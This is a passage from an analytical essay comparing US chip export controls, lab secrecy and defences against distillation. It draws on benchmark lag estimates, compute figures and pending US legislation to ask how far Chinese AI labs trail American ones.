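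Using data centres in Europe may not help Moonshot much, because the rule applies there too. Moonshot would need an operator that has a licence or stays under the threshold. According to The Business Times, the source also said computing capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall.

Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China". A listed company has to be careful about what it tells shareholders, so his warning and Alibaba's deserve more weight than an anonymous one. But executives could also use these warnings later to explain a late model. Ho expects the big companies to cope best because they invested early in data centres in China, while start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent from competitors.

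DeepSeek's trouble in November came too early to be an effect of the rule. Users found that the chatbot no longer continued long conversations left idle for more than seven days and accepted shorter inputs than before. HK01 reports that the company blamed a lack of computing power and that the subject was trending on the social network Weibo on 16 November, the day BIS released the rule and three days before it took effect. DeepSeek's servers had already been overloaded several times that year, and some users begged Liang to start charging for the free service. The trouble is therefore evidence of a real chip shortage at DeepSeek, made worse by offering the service for free.

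### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chips

Critics of the controls argue that each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese chips, so the United States gains a short delay but loses its hold on the market. Some of the evidence supports them. Moonshot now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, and Reuters' source linked the company's exposure directly to the new rule. A scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that he would rather treat the curbs as "a window period to grow ourselves" than complain about them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with the best American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the shift could make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

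The timing is much less favourable to this argument. Four years passed between the first rule and the end of 2026, and in the third year Nvidia still had more than half of the Chinese market. A customer who switches to Huawei today waits more than a year, because new orders cannot raise the output of a full factory. Lin said in Beijing that designing a new chip takes about three years, so a project begun in response to the November rule would deliver around the end of 2029. Extra demand can pay for new factories, but those need equipment that the United States and its allies also restrict. The MATCH Act, one of three chip bills that members of Congress are trying to attach to the 2027 defence budget law, would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict more of it.

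It is also hard to say how much of the push for Chinese chips comes from American policy. Huawei released its first Ascend chip for training in 2019, three years before the October 2022 rule, though the United States had put Huawei on a trade blacklist that year. In 2026 Beijing turned away 600,000 Nvidia H200s that Washington was willing to license, to protect its own chipmakers. It would probably favour them without the controls too, but with less help from China's AI labs, which mostly want to buy Nvidia.

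Triolo calls 2027 the critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Chan's test is whether a lab can train a model entirely on Chinese chips. If DeepSeek's Huawei chips arrive on time and it trains a large model on them without serious trouble, other labs will have a proven method to copy, and the delay from losing Nvidia chips will depend mostly on how many chips SMIC can make.

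## Comparing labs that have chips with labs that have know-how

If chips alone decided how good a lab's models are, the labs that can buy as many as they like, such as Elon Musk's xAI, would lead. Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Outside estimates of the November rule's threshold imply roughly 750 H100s per megawatt, so Colossus 2 could hold about 700,000. That is 35 times the stock that Liang claimed for DeepSeek, and the gap in computing power is probably larger because newer chips do more work per watt.

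xAI is nevertheless not in the lead. Its Grok 4.7 scored 46 on version 4.3.2 of Artificial Analysis's index. HK01 gives the same score for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, when Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, reported a similar score for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September. HK01 doesn't name the version of the index behind its figures, so Grok and Kimi may be a few points apart, but neither was near the top. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a set of tests from a company that sells training data, includes 60 software tasks in which the model has to choose a design and spot hidden risks. Kimi K3.1 Pro managed 16.7%, Grok 4.7 less than 12.8%, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, 50.6%.

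Chips got xAI to the frontier once. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and lists estimated training compute beside it. Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025, level with the best models from OpenAI and Google, which was fast for a company founded in 2023. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 with about an eighth of Grok 4's training compute. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with little more than 1% of Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI marks its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, but they would have to be very far off for xAI to look efficient.

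So having plenty of chips is not enough, though it is hard to tell what xAI lacks. Several of its founding researchers came from OpenAI and Google, so it started with some knowledge of the leaders' methods. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the Colossus 2 data centre was used for Grok 4.7, and much of it may have come into use too late to help.

### Meta before and after its hiring

Meta had large budgets in 2025, but the Llama 4 models it released that April were weak. Over the summer it hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, in charge of its AI work. The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 155.1 on the ECI, a level Anthropic and OpenAI had reached two months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out 12 days after Muse Spark and scored 151.6, which Google's Gemini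 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

Muse Spark has stayed between the leaders' models and the Chinese labs' models on Artificial Analysis's index. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 of the index in September, in a post that The Code reprints, Muse Spark 1.3 had 48 points, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each had 53, and the best Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, each had 44. But on Surge AI's software tasks, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 12.8%, below Kimi K3.1 Pro.

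Meta's is the strongest case for the value of know-how. The company already had plenty of chips when it hired people who knew how rivals worked, and within a year it was close to the frontier. But in that year it also bought many more chips and changed its management and its approach to data. The hiring may have worked so quickly only because the recruits had so much compute. If so, a lab with a twentieth of Meta's chips could have hired the same people and achieved much less.

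The opposite case would be a lab with the leaders' know-how but few chips. Thinking Machines comes closest, since Mira Murati founded it with other former OpenAI staff. In November its Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the index, the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, another small model that had been out for several months, according to Tom's Hardware. On Surge AI's tasks its larger Inkling 2 Small got 14.1%. Mistral, which can buy any chip it can afford and has also recruited from OpenAI, got 13.9%. With only 60 tasks, these scores are too close to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 16.7% to rank the three labs, but all three are far below the best model's 50.6%. The results suggest that neither insider knowledge nor freedom from export controls puts a lab at the front without the money for a great deal of compute.

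### What a change of tests does to the gap

The followers' best result came in July 2026, when Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking while costing 40% less. Arena bases this ranking on people's votes between anonymous answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that the American lead may have collapsed. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* counted K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and ahead of Claude Fable 5, the stronger model, on 12.

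In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 within three points of Fable 5. In September, on version 4.3 of its benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 44 and Fable 5 scored 50. The models were the same, but version 4.3 had new tests, including 657 business tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce.

Scores from different versions therefore cannot safely be compared, but the gap between the best American and best Chinese model can be measured within each set.

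| Scores from | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 44 | 9 |
| Late October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
| Late November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

The scale clearly moved between September and October, because GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 53 to 57. It probably moved less between October and November, since Kimi K3.1 Pro gained only one point. Most of the widening of the gap in November therefore seems to come from Anthropic's new model rather than the change of method.

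The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese models just 3% behind on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. In Artificial Analysis's October scores, the same DeepSeek model had 32 against Anthropic's 58. A percentage gap in scores also doesn't translate into time, because models' scores bunch together on a test that they have nearly mastered.

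### How researchers measure the lag in months

Researchers usually measure a follower's lag by finding the earliest leading model that did as well as the follower's new one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that score. By June, the best closed model, Fable 5, was at 60. The lag measures only how long ago a leader reached the follower's level, so it can stay short while the leaders jump ahead.

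The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs models on its own servers and combines the results with a method from school testing. It assumes that a model of ability $\theta_i$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta_j$ with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

The method then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, so it can rank models that have not all taken the same tests. It gives each subject equal weight. In its May assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put that model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

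CAISI judged V4 Pro to be similar to GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro matched models only two months older. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and two of them were not public, so DeepSeek could hardly have prepared for those.

The most recent overall assessment, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), found a similar mismatch. Z.ai placed its model's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a public set of software repairs, GLM-5.2 solved 75% and Opus 4.8 solved 87%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

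In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cyber skills only. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also had them attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old models on the short tasks, but on the network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such simulations. It also thinks its setup slightly understates what open models can do.

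Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, which in practice mostly means Chinese models with American ones. In May, it used the ECI to estimate that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later findings of longer lags on particular skills: about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, and six to seven for cyber. Tom's Hardware describes what appears to be the cyber finding as a gap in intelligence, which is broader than what Epoch AI measured.

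| Measured by | Follower's model | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's report | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests DeepSeek chose | 2 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | ECI | 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All subjects | 6 |
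| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | All subjects | 8 |

In the only joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the network's 32 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. When asked to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's code into attacks, it never gained full control of the program, while the strongest models did so in about 20 cases. The assessment does not estimate the lag in months.

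### Why Liang's figure is longer

Liang reportedly told investors in May that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind, which is longer than every measured lag. One reason is that he was talking about his own lab, while most of the measurements follow the best open model at the time, which often isn't DeepSeek's. In September its V4 Pro had 36 points on the index, eight fewer than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The eight-month lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek is the closest match to what he was describing. In the DIGITIMES version of his remarks, he gave six to 18 months for Chinese AI as a whole, and the lower end of that range agrees with CAISI.

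Public benchmarks also understate the gap between followers and leaders, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, which compared results on public and private benchmarks. A follower can tune its models to public tests, sometimes without meaning to, because the questions and answers circulate on the internet. Part of the difference may come from how people run private tests. To keep their questions from leaking, they often use outside companies to host open models, and some hosts serve a model badly, which can lower its scores.

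OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. DeepSeek's V3.2, which Epoch AI scores about level with o3, came out in December 2025, seven and a half months after o3's release and more than eleven after its announcement, though OpenAI kept working on o3 between the two dates. Followers also hold finished models before release, so comparing release dates misstates the lag only by the difference between the two labs' delays. But leaders have more reason to wait, because their lead gives them time for safety tests and they often reserve a strong model for selected customers.

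A lag measured on one narrow skill can be shorter or longer than the general lag. CAISI found GLM-5.2 less far behind in cyber than overall, while Epoch AI found a longer lag in cyber than on its general index. AISI's estimate of four to seven months in cyber therefore can't stand in for a general lag. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Liang may have meant the time his lab would need to reach the leaders' present level, which would be longer than the time since the leaders passed his lab's level.

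### The missing factor of eight

The lag formula can run backwards. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of $g$ a year, a lag of $L$ years means that the follower has $D = g^{L}$ times less of it. At $g = 15$, the four months that Epoch AI measured give

$$D = 15^{4/12} \approx 2.5$$

Liang said that the leaders had about 20 times DeepSeek's compute. Something seems to make up for a factor of about eight, though that figure depends heavily on which estimate of the lag is right.

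| Lag | Shortage of effective compute at $g = 15$ | What remains of a 20-fold shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.6× | 13× |
| 4 months | 2.5× | 8× |
| 6 months | 3.9× | 5× |
| 8 months | 6.1× | 3× |
| 13 months | 19× | 1× |

If $g$ is 30 instead of 15, the four-month figure becomes about six months, and if $g$ is 9, it becomes about ten. The recent arrival of DeepSeek's chips suggests a fortyfold shortage, which would double every entry in the last column.

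Some of the factor of eight comes from combining figures for different labs. The twentyfold chip shortage is DeepSeek's, but the four-month lag is for a group that Moonshot and Z.ai often lead, and neither of those two has disclosed how many chips it has. Using the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek itself reduces the factor to about three. The reduction would be similar if benchmarks understated the group's lag by half, since its true lag would then also be eight months.

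But the followers' models can also do practical work. In the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, whereas nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update, which a model that had only memorised test answers could not do.

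A follower can also put more of its compute into the model that people test, while leaders spread theirs over customers, experiments and several product lines. Judging by MiniMax's larger share of spending on final runs, this accounts for a factor of 1.3 to 2.4, depending on whether its video models count. Epoch AI's estimates for single runs allow a more direct check. GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, which came out nearly six months later and scored slightly lower. At $g = 15$, a lag of that length implies a 3.6-fold shortage, so comparing runs instead of whole companies leaves a factor of only about three to explain.

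Better methods could supply that factor. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came out within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025 and took almost the same amount of compute. Qwen scored 145.8 on the ECI and OpenAI's model scored 140.8. However, the margins of error overlap, and OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away. Lee Kai-fu, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, roughly estimates that DeepSeek's models are 10% less capable than the leaders' at 5–10% of the cost, according to The Standard. He credits the engineering habits that DeepSeek brought from its hedge fund.

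Chinese labs are unlikely to have a lasting eightfold advantage in methods, though. They publish much of what they find, so the leaders can copy it, while the leaders keep their own methods hidden. The Chinese labs also have fewer people to find new methods. Qian writes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, the same fraction Liang gave for compute.

Distillation avoids this objection because it lets a follower benefit from the leaders' compute without better methods. Epoch AI guessed that copying and distillation together could shrink a tenfold gap several-fold. A threefold reduction would cover about half of the missing factor on a logarithmic scale, or all of it in the comparison between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5.

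Followers should then be weakest where they can't copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is one reason K3 did poorly on cyber attacks, and the public versions of the leading models do block many requests for help with them. But Z.ai's GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this pattern, because CAISI found it closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, and Anthropic accuses Z.ai of distillation too.

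These explanations together could account for more than the whole gap. An eight-month lag leaves a factor of about three to explain, and a larger share of compute for the final run plus a modest amount of distillation would explain it without any advantage in methods. The data can't show how much each explanation contributes, because only a handful of labs can be compared, most of them hide their compute, and they differ simultaneously in money, staff, age and access to the leaders' models.

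The newest evidence is that the gap widened to 18 points in November. That month's chip rule can't be the cause, because it had been in force for only about a week. Tighter defences against distillation fit the timing better, since Anthropic and the other leaders had been strengthening theirs since the spring. But the timing fits a simpler explanation just as well, that Anthropic released an unusually strong model and the Chinese labs had not yet responded.

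## Restricting publication compared with restricting hardware

By December 2026 Chinese labs faced three restrictions. The leading American labs kept their methods secret and had made distillation, or training on their models' answers, harder. The US government limited the chips that Chinese companies could buy or rent. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the chip rules and the defences against distillation amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term, The Straits Times reports. People who compare secrecy with chip controls often treat secrecy and the defences against distillation as one restriction, although the two differ in how fast they work, whom they burden and how they fail.

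| | Keeping methods secret | Blocking distillation | Denying chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| First effect on followers | When the leaders find something new and hide it | Within months, mostly on post-training | At once for rented chips, after one to two years for new purchases |
| How long it lasts | Until another lab rediscovers, leaks or publishes the method | Until followers get round the defences or make the data themselves | Until Chinese factories make enough good chips |
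| Who pays | Leaders, universities and small labs that would have read the papers | The leaders and their honest customers | Chip sellers and data centres abroad |
| Who enforces it | Each lab | Each lab, with some help from the others | The US government, chip companies and allied governments |
| Effect on the leaders' own pace | Slower, by an uncertain amount | Little | Little |

### How soon each restriction works, and for how long

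When a lab stops publishing, its old papers remain available, so followers lose nothing at first. Their disadvantage grows as the leaders find new methods and hide them, but it can disappear quickly because methods are very easy to copy. Smuggling 1,000 chips into China adds only 1,000 chips to the country's supply, whereas a leaked method can help every lab that hears about it. Chip controls can therefore keep followers short of chips despite steady smuggling. A single paper can end the secrecy around a method, as DeepSeek's paper on R1 did for reasoning models.

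Kyle Chan told VOA he expected blocking distillation to hurt intermediate releases before limits on rented compute hurt flagships. That makes sense because labs update a model's post-training every few months and want fresh data each time, but pre-train a new flagship perhaps once or twice a year.

The leaders also have to keep renewing these defences. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature that stops users from altering the earlier part of a conversation. Presumably a distiller could otherwise rewrite that part to get the model to repeat its hidden reasoning.

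If distillation helps a follower as much as tripling its compute, and the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, blocking distillation completely would put the follower about five months further behind. At the same growth rate, the November chip rule sets the average Chinese lab back by at most 3.5 months by the end of 2027. But the threefold figure is a guess, and a complete block is unlikely because followers can distill other models instead.

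Chip controls usually take longer than publication limits to affect a lab's models. A Chinese lab that can't buy new chips still has its old ones. Buying and installing the new ones might have taken six to 12 months, and producing a finished model with them another six to 18, so the loss appears one to two and a half years later. The shortage keeps growing after that, because the leaders install each new generation of chips and the follower doesn't. Rented chips are an exception to the delay, since a data centre can cut off a customer overnight.

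### Who can enforce them

A lab can start keeping secrets without anyone's permission. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of a given breakthrough, so the lab could vet them, separate them from other teams and watch them closely. He thinks adopting the practices of secretive hedge funds would be enough against ordinary industrial spying. To withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence, he wants data centres with no connection to outside networks, security clearances, and researchers working in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping, which he thinks only a government could organise.

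He accepts that this would slow research. A lab whose security measures slow it by 10% loses ground to its competitors, so no lab wants to go first, but he argues that the country gains if every lab adopts them. America would then keep 90% of its speed as an advantage, instead of losing the whole advantage to theft. This comparison overstates the benefit of secrecy because it assumes that China gets everything without the measures and nothing with them, but DeepSeek seems to have matched o1 without stealing anything.

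Each lab can detect distillation only in its own traffic, and a follower needs only one careless provider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore share some information about suspicious accounts. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a Just Security article by a member of the Law Reform Institute, cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that the labs shared little because they were unsure what antitrust law let competitors share. It suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue a statement like their 2014 one, which assured companies that they could exchange information about cyber attacks.

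Chips are easier to police than training recipes. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, and his co-authors explained in 2024 that large clusters are hard to hide, regulators can count chips, sellers can refuse a buyer, and only a few companies make the best chips. A recipe has none of these features, since anyone who has it can email it and still keep a copy.

Chip controls depend on a government that wants to enforce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. It also cites a New York Times report about Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company and large Nvidia customer. According to that report, Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for suspected smuggling for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted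 them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026.

The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes* describes a Senate bill that would extend the time limit for prosecuting smuggling cases from five years to ten. The bill's sponsors say these cases often take more than five years.

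### What the law says about publishing

American export law does almost nothing to stop a lab from publishing its methods. The rules that BIS administers cover know-how as well as goods, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) excludes unclassified technology that its owner has published. The narrow exceptions include encryption software and files for making guns. An older edition, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), gives the example of a scientist who wants to send a foreign journal a paper on research that would normally need an export licence. The scientist needs no licence because publication will make the results public.

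The rules also exclude fundamental research that researchers intend to publish. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* describes this as research whose results people ordinarily share, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A leading lab's secret recipe doesn't qualify, so if BIS put that kind of know-how on its list, it could require a licence before OpenAI gave a recipe to a Chinese company. OpenAI could still post the same recipe on its website without a licence. To restrict publication, the government would have to change the rule, and courts would probably have to decide whether the change violated freedom of speech.

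The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to treating a model as a controlled export. It created a new category for model parameters, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The category covered only certain advanced closed models, so a developer could still have released its parameters publicly, and it did not cover papers about training. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that BIS had not yet published a formal notice, so the rule was then still in the regulations, though unenforced.

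In April 2026 Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced a bill in Congress to address distillation. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) aims to prevent foreign adversaries from "extracting key technical features" of closed American models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. Officials would have 180 days to identify foreign companies that had done this, and would publish a list. A government committee would vote on whether to add those companies to the trade blacklist, and the president could choose to freeze their property.

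The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government only $35 million up to 2031. American cloud companies would pay more, because they would have to check whether their customers belonged to a blacklisted lab.

A blacklisted company needs a licence for American goods and technology, so blacklisting a lab for distilling would tighten the chip controls on it. That is a weak threat to a lab that already struggles to buy American chips, but a stronger one to a company with a large business abroad, such as Alibaba.

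The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill's aim, because existing laws on hacking and trade secrets are probably too weak against organised, state-backed campaigns. But it says the bill needs changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research, because an academic who collects thousands of a model's answers may look much like a distiller.

The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass it. According to Zhou, the administration had not blacklisted any Chinese lab for distillation by mid-October. A smaller bill from late October would have the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards against them (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST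 With AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

Neither bill would limit what an American lab publishes. Congress has put more effort into restricting chips. Lau and colleagues name four chip bills whose provisions lawmakers were trying to add to the defence budget law at the end of November. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, for example, Chinese buyers could never get the top tier of chips, whether by purchase or by renting time on them from abroad.

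### Amodei's case for chip controls

Aschenbrenner ranks secrets above chips because he thinks followers without the next big method would be stuck however many chips they had. Amodei ranked chips above secrets in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 had set off a fall of about 17% in Nvidia's share price. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that R1 made chip controls more important, though many people took it as proof that the controls had failed.

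He first argues that companies don't cut their training budgets when training gets cheaper. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a given result. A lab that planned to spend $100 million could get the same model for $50 million, but it spends the $100 million anyway and gets a better model. American labs would therefore soon use the methods DeepSeek invented to save chips in training runs costing billions. If he is right, an efficient published method is most useful to the lab with the most chips.

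He also thought DeepSeek's low costs were normal. He estimated that the cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek's V3 was worse than the best American models by about as much as halving their compute would make them. V3 would therefore be on trend if it cost an eighth as much to train as American models from a year earlier. He thought R1 was cheap because reinforcement learning was new. Raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so several companies could make them at once, but he expected this to end as spending rose to hundreds of millions of dollars.

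Amodei expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that export controls on chips were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of them, and that $1 billion of trade can be hidden but $100 billion cannot. He called well-enforced controls the most important factor in whether only the United States and its allies would have such AI.

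His forecast about DeepSeek's compute has held up well. He guessed that the major American labs had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek and expected the gap to grow greatly. Sixteen months later, Liang put the gap at about twentyfold. The two figures use different counts of DeepSeek's chips, but the gap clearly grew.

His other expectations have been less accurate. Chinese labs kept releasing strong reasoning models through 2026, about four months behind the leaders on Epoch AI's general index. If the rough estimates of rented compute are right, Chinese firms together had the equivalent of about 3 million H100s by the end of 2026, so the controls did not keep China from getting millions of chips. But many companies share those chips, so the controls may have kept any one Chinese lab from getting enough.

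A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site, objected in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* that China could steal the first such models almost immediately, so chips alone would not preserve the lead. The commenter conceded that China might not have enough chips to run them at a competitive scale. Aschenbrenner also worried about this theft and proposed security as the remedy. Against theft, the two restrictions complement each other, since security makes stealing a model harder and chip controls limit how many copies the thief can run.

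Anthropic's position has since widened. In a written statement to a Senate committee in December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, who leads its national security policy, named energy, talent and compute as the resources that determine who leads, and said that China "meaningfully lags only on compute" (Chhabra, 2025). He did not list methods. This is close to what Liang told his investors. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company was asking for tighter chip controls, arguing that Chinese competitors were closing the gap through distillation. The campaign group FDD Action (2026) calls distillation a loophole in the chip controls. This fits, because a lab that trains on Claude's answers is benefiting from chips it could not have bought. On this view, blocking distillation belongs with the chip controls more than with secrecy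 about methods.

### Nvidia's case against chip controls

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was for years one of the most vocal advocates in Washington for continued chip sales to China. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure, arguing that they had cost American companies sales and pushed Chinese competitors to develop faster. Lau and colleagues write that in December 2025, after months of his lobbying, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

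People who don't sell chips have made similar arguments. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress, because its engineers are learning to do more with fewer resources, while American companies lose sales around the world. The political economy magazine Phenomenal World (2025) considers the restrictions at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

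The claim about lost sales is true, but Washington isn't the only cause, since Beijing held up about 600,000 H200s. Nvidia loses little for now if it can sell all its chips to other buyers, but it would lose more if demand outside China weakened. It might also lose its Chinese customers for good, since engineers who have moved their software to Huawei's chips have less reason to come back.

The claim about innovation is harder to accept. Amodei disputed it at the time, saying that DeepSeek had nearly as many chips as American labs and that the controls were not the main reason for its inventions. The later period, when DeepSeek's shortage was much worse, is a stronger test. Chinese labs kept inventing ways to save compute, but Liang and the Tencent and Alibaba executives all still said they wanted more compute. They would have had less reason to say so if they believed the shortage was helping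 their companies.

Huang's argument became somewhat less persuasive in November 2026, when he left his job for 11 days in a scandal over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia has since said that it will require some cloud companies abroad to verify where its chips are.

### Side effects

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check how a model works. When DeepSeek submitted R1 to Nature, the referees could ask whether it had copied OpenAI's reasoning, and DeepSeek had to answer. OpenAI published no comparable account of how it trained o1. To defend against distillation, Anthropic and OpenAI also show customers only summaries of a model's reasoning, but researchers need the full text to check whether the model's stated reasons match what it does. A company can show the full text privately to a government institute, but most academics still can't see it.

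Blocking distillation may also make AI safer in one respect. The Center for Data Innovation warns that a distilled model can inherit a leader's abilities without its safeguards. According to Just Security, blacklisting the first lab to distill a model would not stop those abilities from spreading, because other labs can pick them up from that lab's papers and open-weight models.

The same openness is useful to everyone else, including Americans. If a chip shortage slows DeepSeek and Moonshot, they will have fewer discoveries to publish. The sanctions in Huizenga's bill could do more direct harm because they would raise hard legal questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, as Just Security points out.

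Denying China chips also pushes it to develop its own. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next generation of Qwen models was training on the company's in-house chips. If those models are competitive, they will be strong evidence for Nvidia's case against the restrictions. In the same report, the founder of an education company says that companies building applications on other people's models have hardly noticed the restrictions, because few of them train models.

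Blocking distillation also pushes followers towards a substitute. A lab that can't collect Claude's answers has to pay people to write and grade examples, or build better graders of its own. That is slow and expensive, but the lab gains a skill it lacked. If Liang's one-year forecast for high-quality data is right, further blocking would then delay Chinese labs much less.

### The effect on the leaders' own pace

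Chip controls on China don't reduce the leaders' supply of chips and may increase it slightly, because factories can't meet demand and selling less to China leaves more for American buyers. But the leaders have fewer new methods to use when the followers discover less. At least three of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue, about a twelfth, came from DeepSeek. If all the methods were equally useful and the leaders would never have found those three themselves, methods would improve about 8% more slowly on a logarithmic scale without DeepSeek. If methods improve threefold a year and compute grows fivefold, methods account for about 40% of the leaders' progress. Their overall progress would then be about 3% slower, and what now takes them 12 months would take 12.4.

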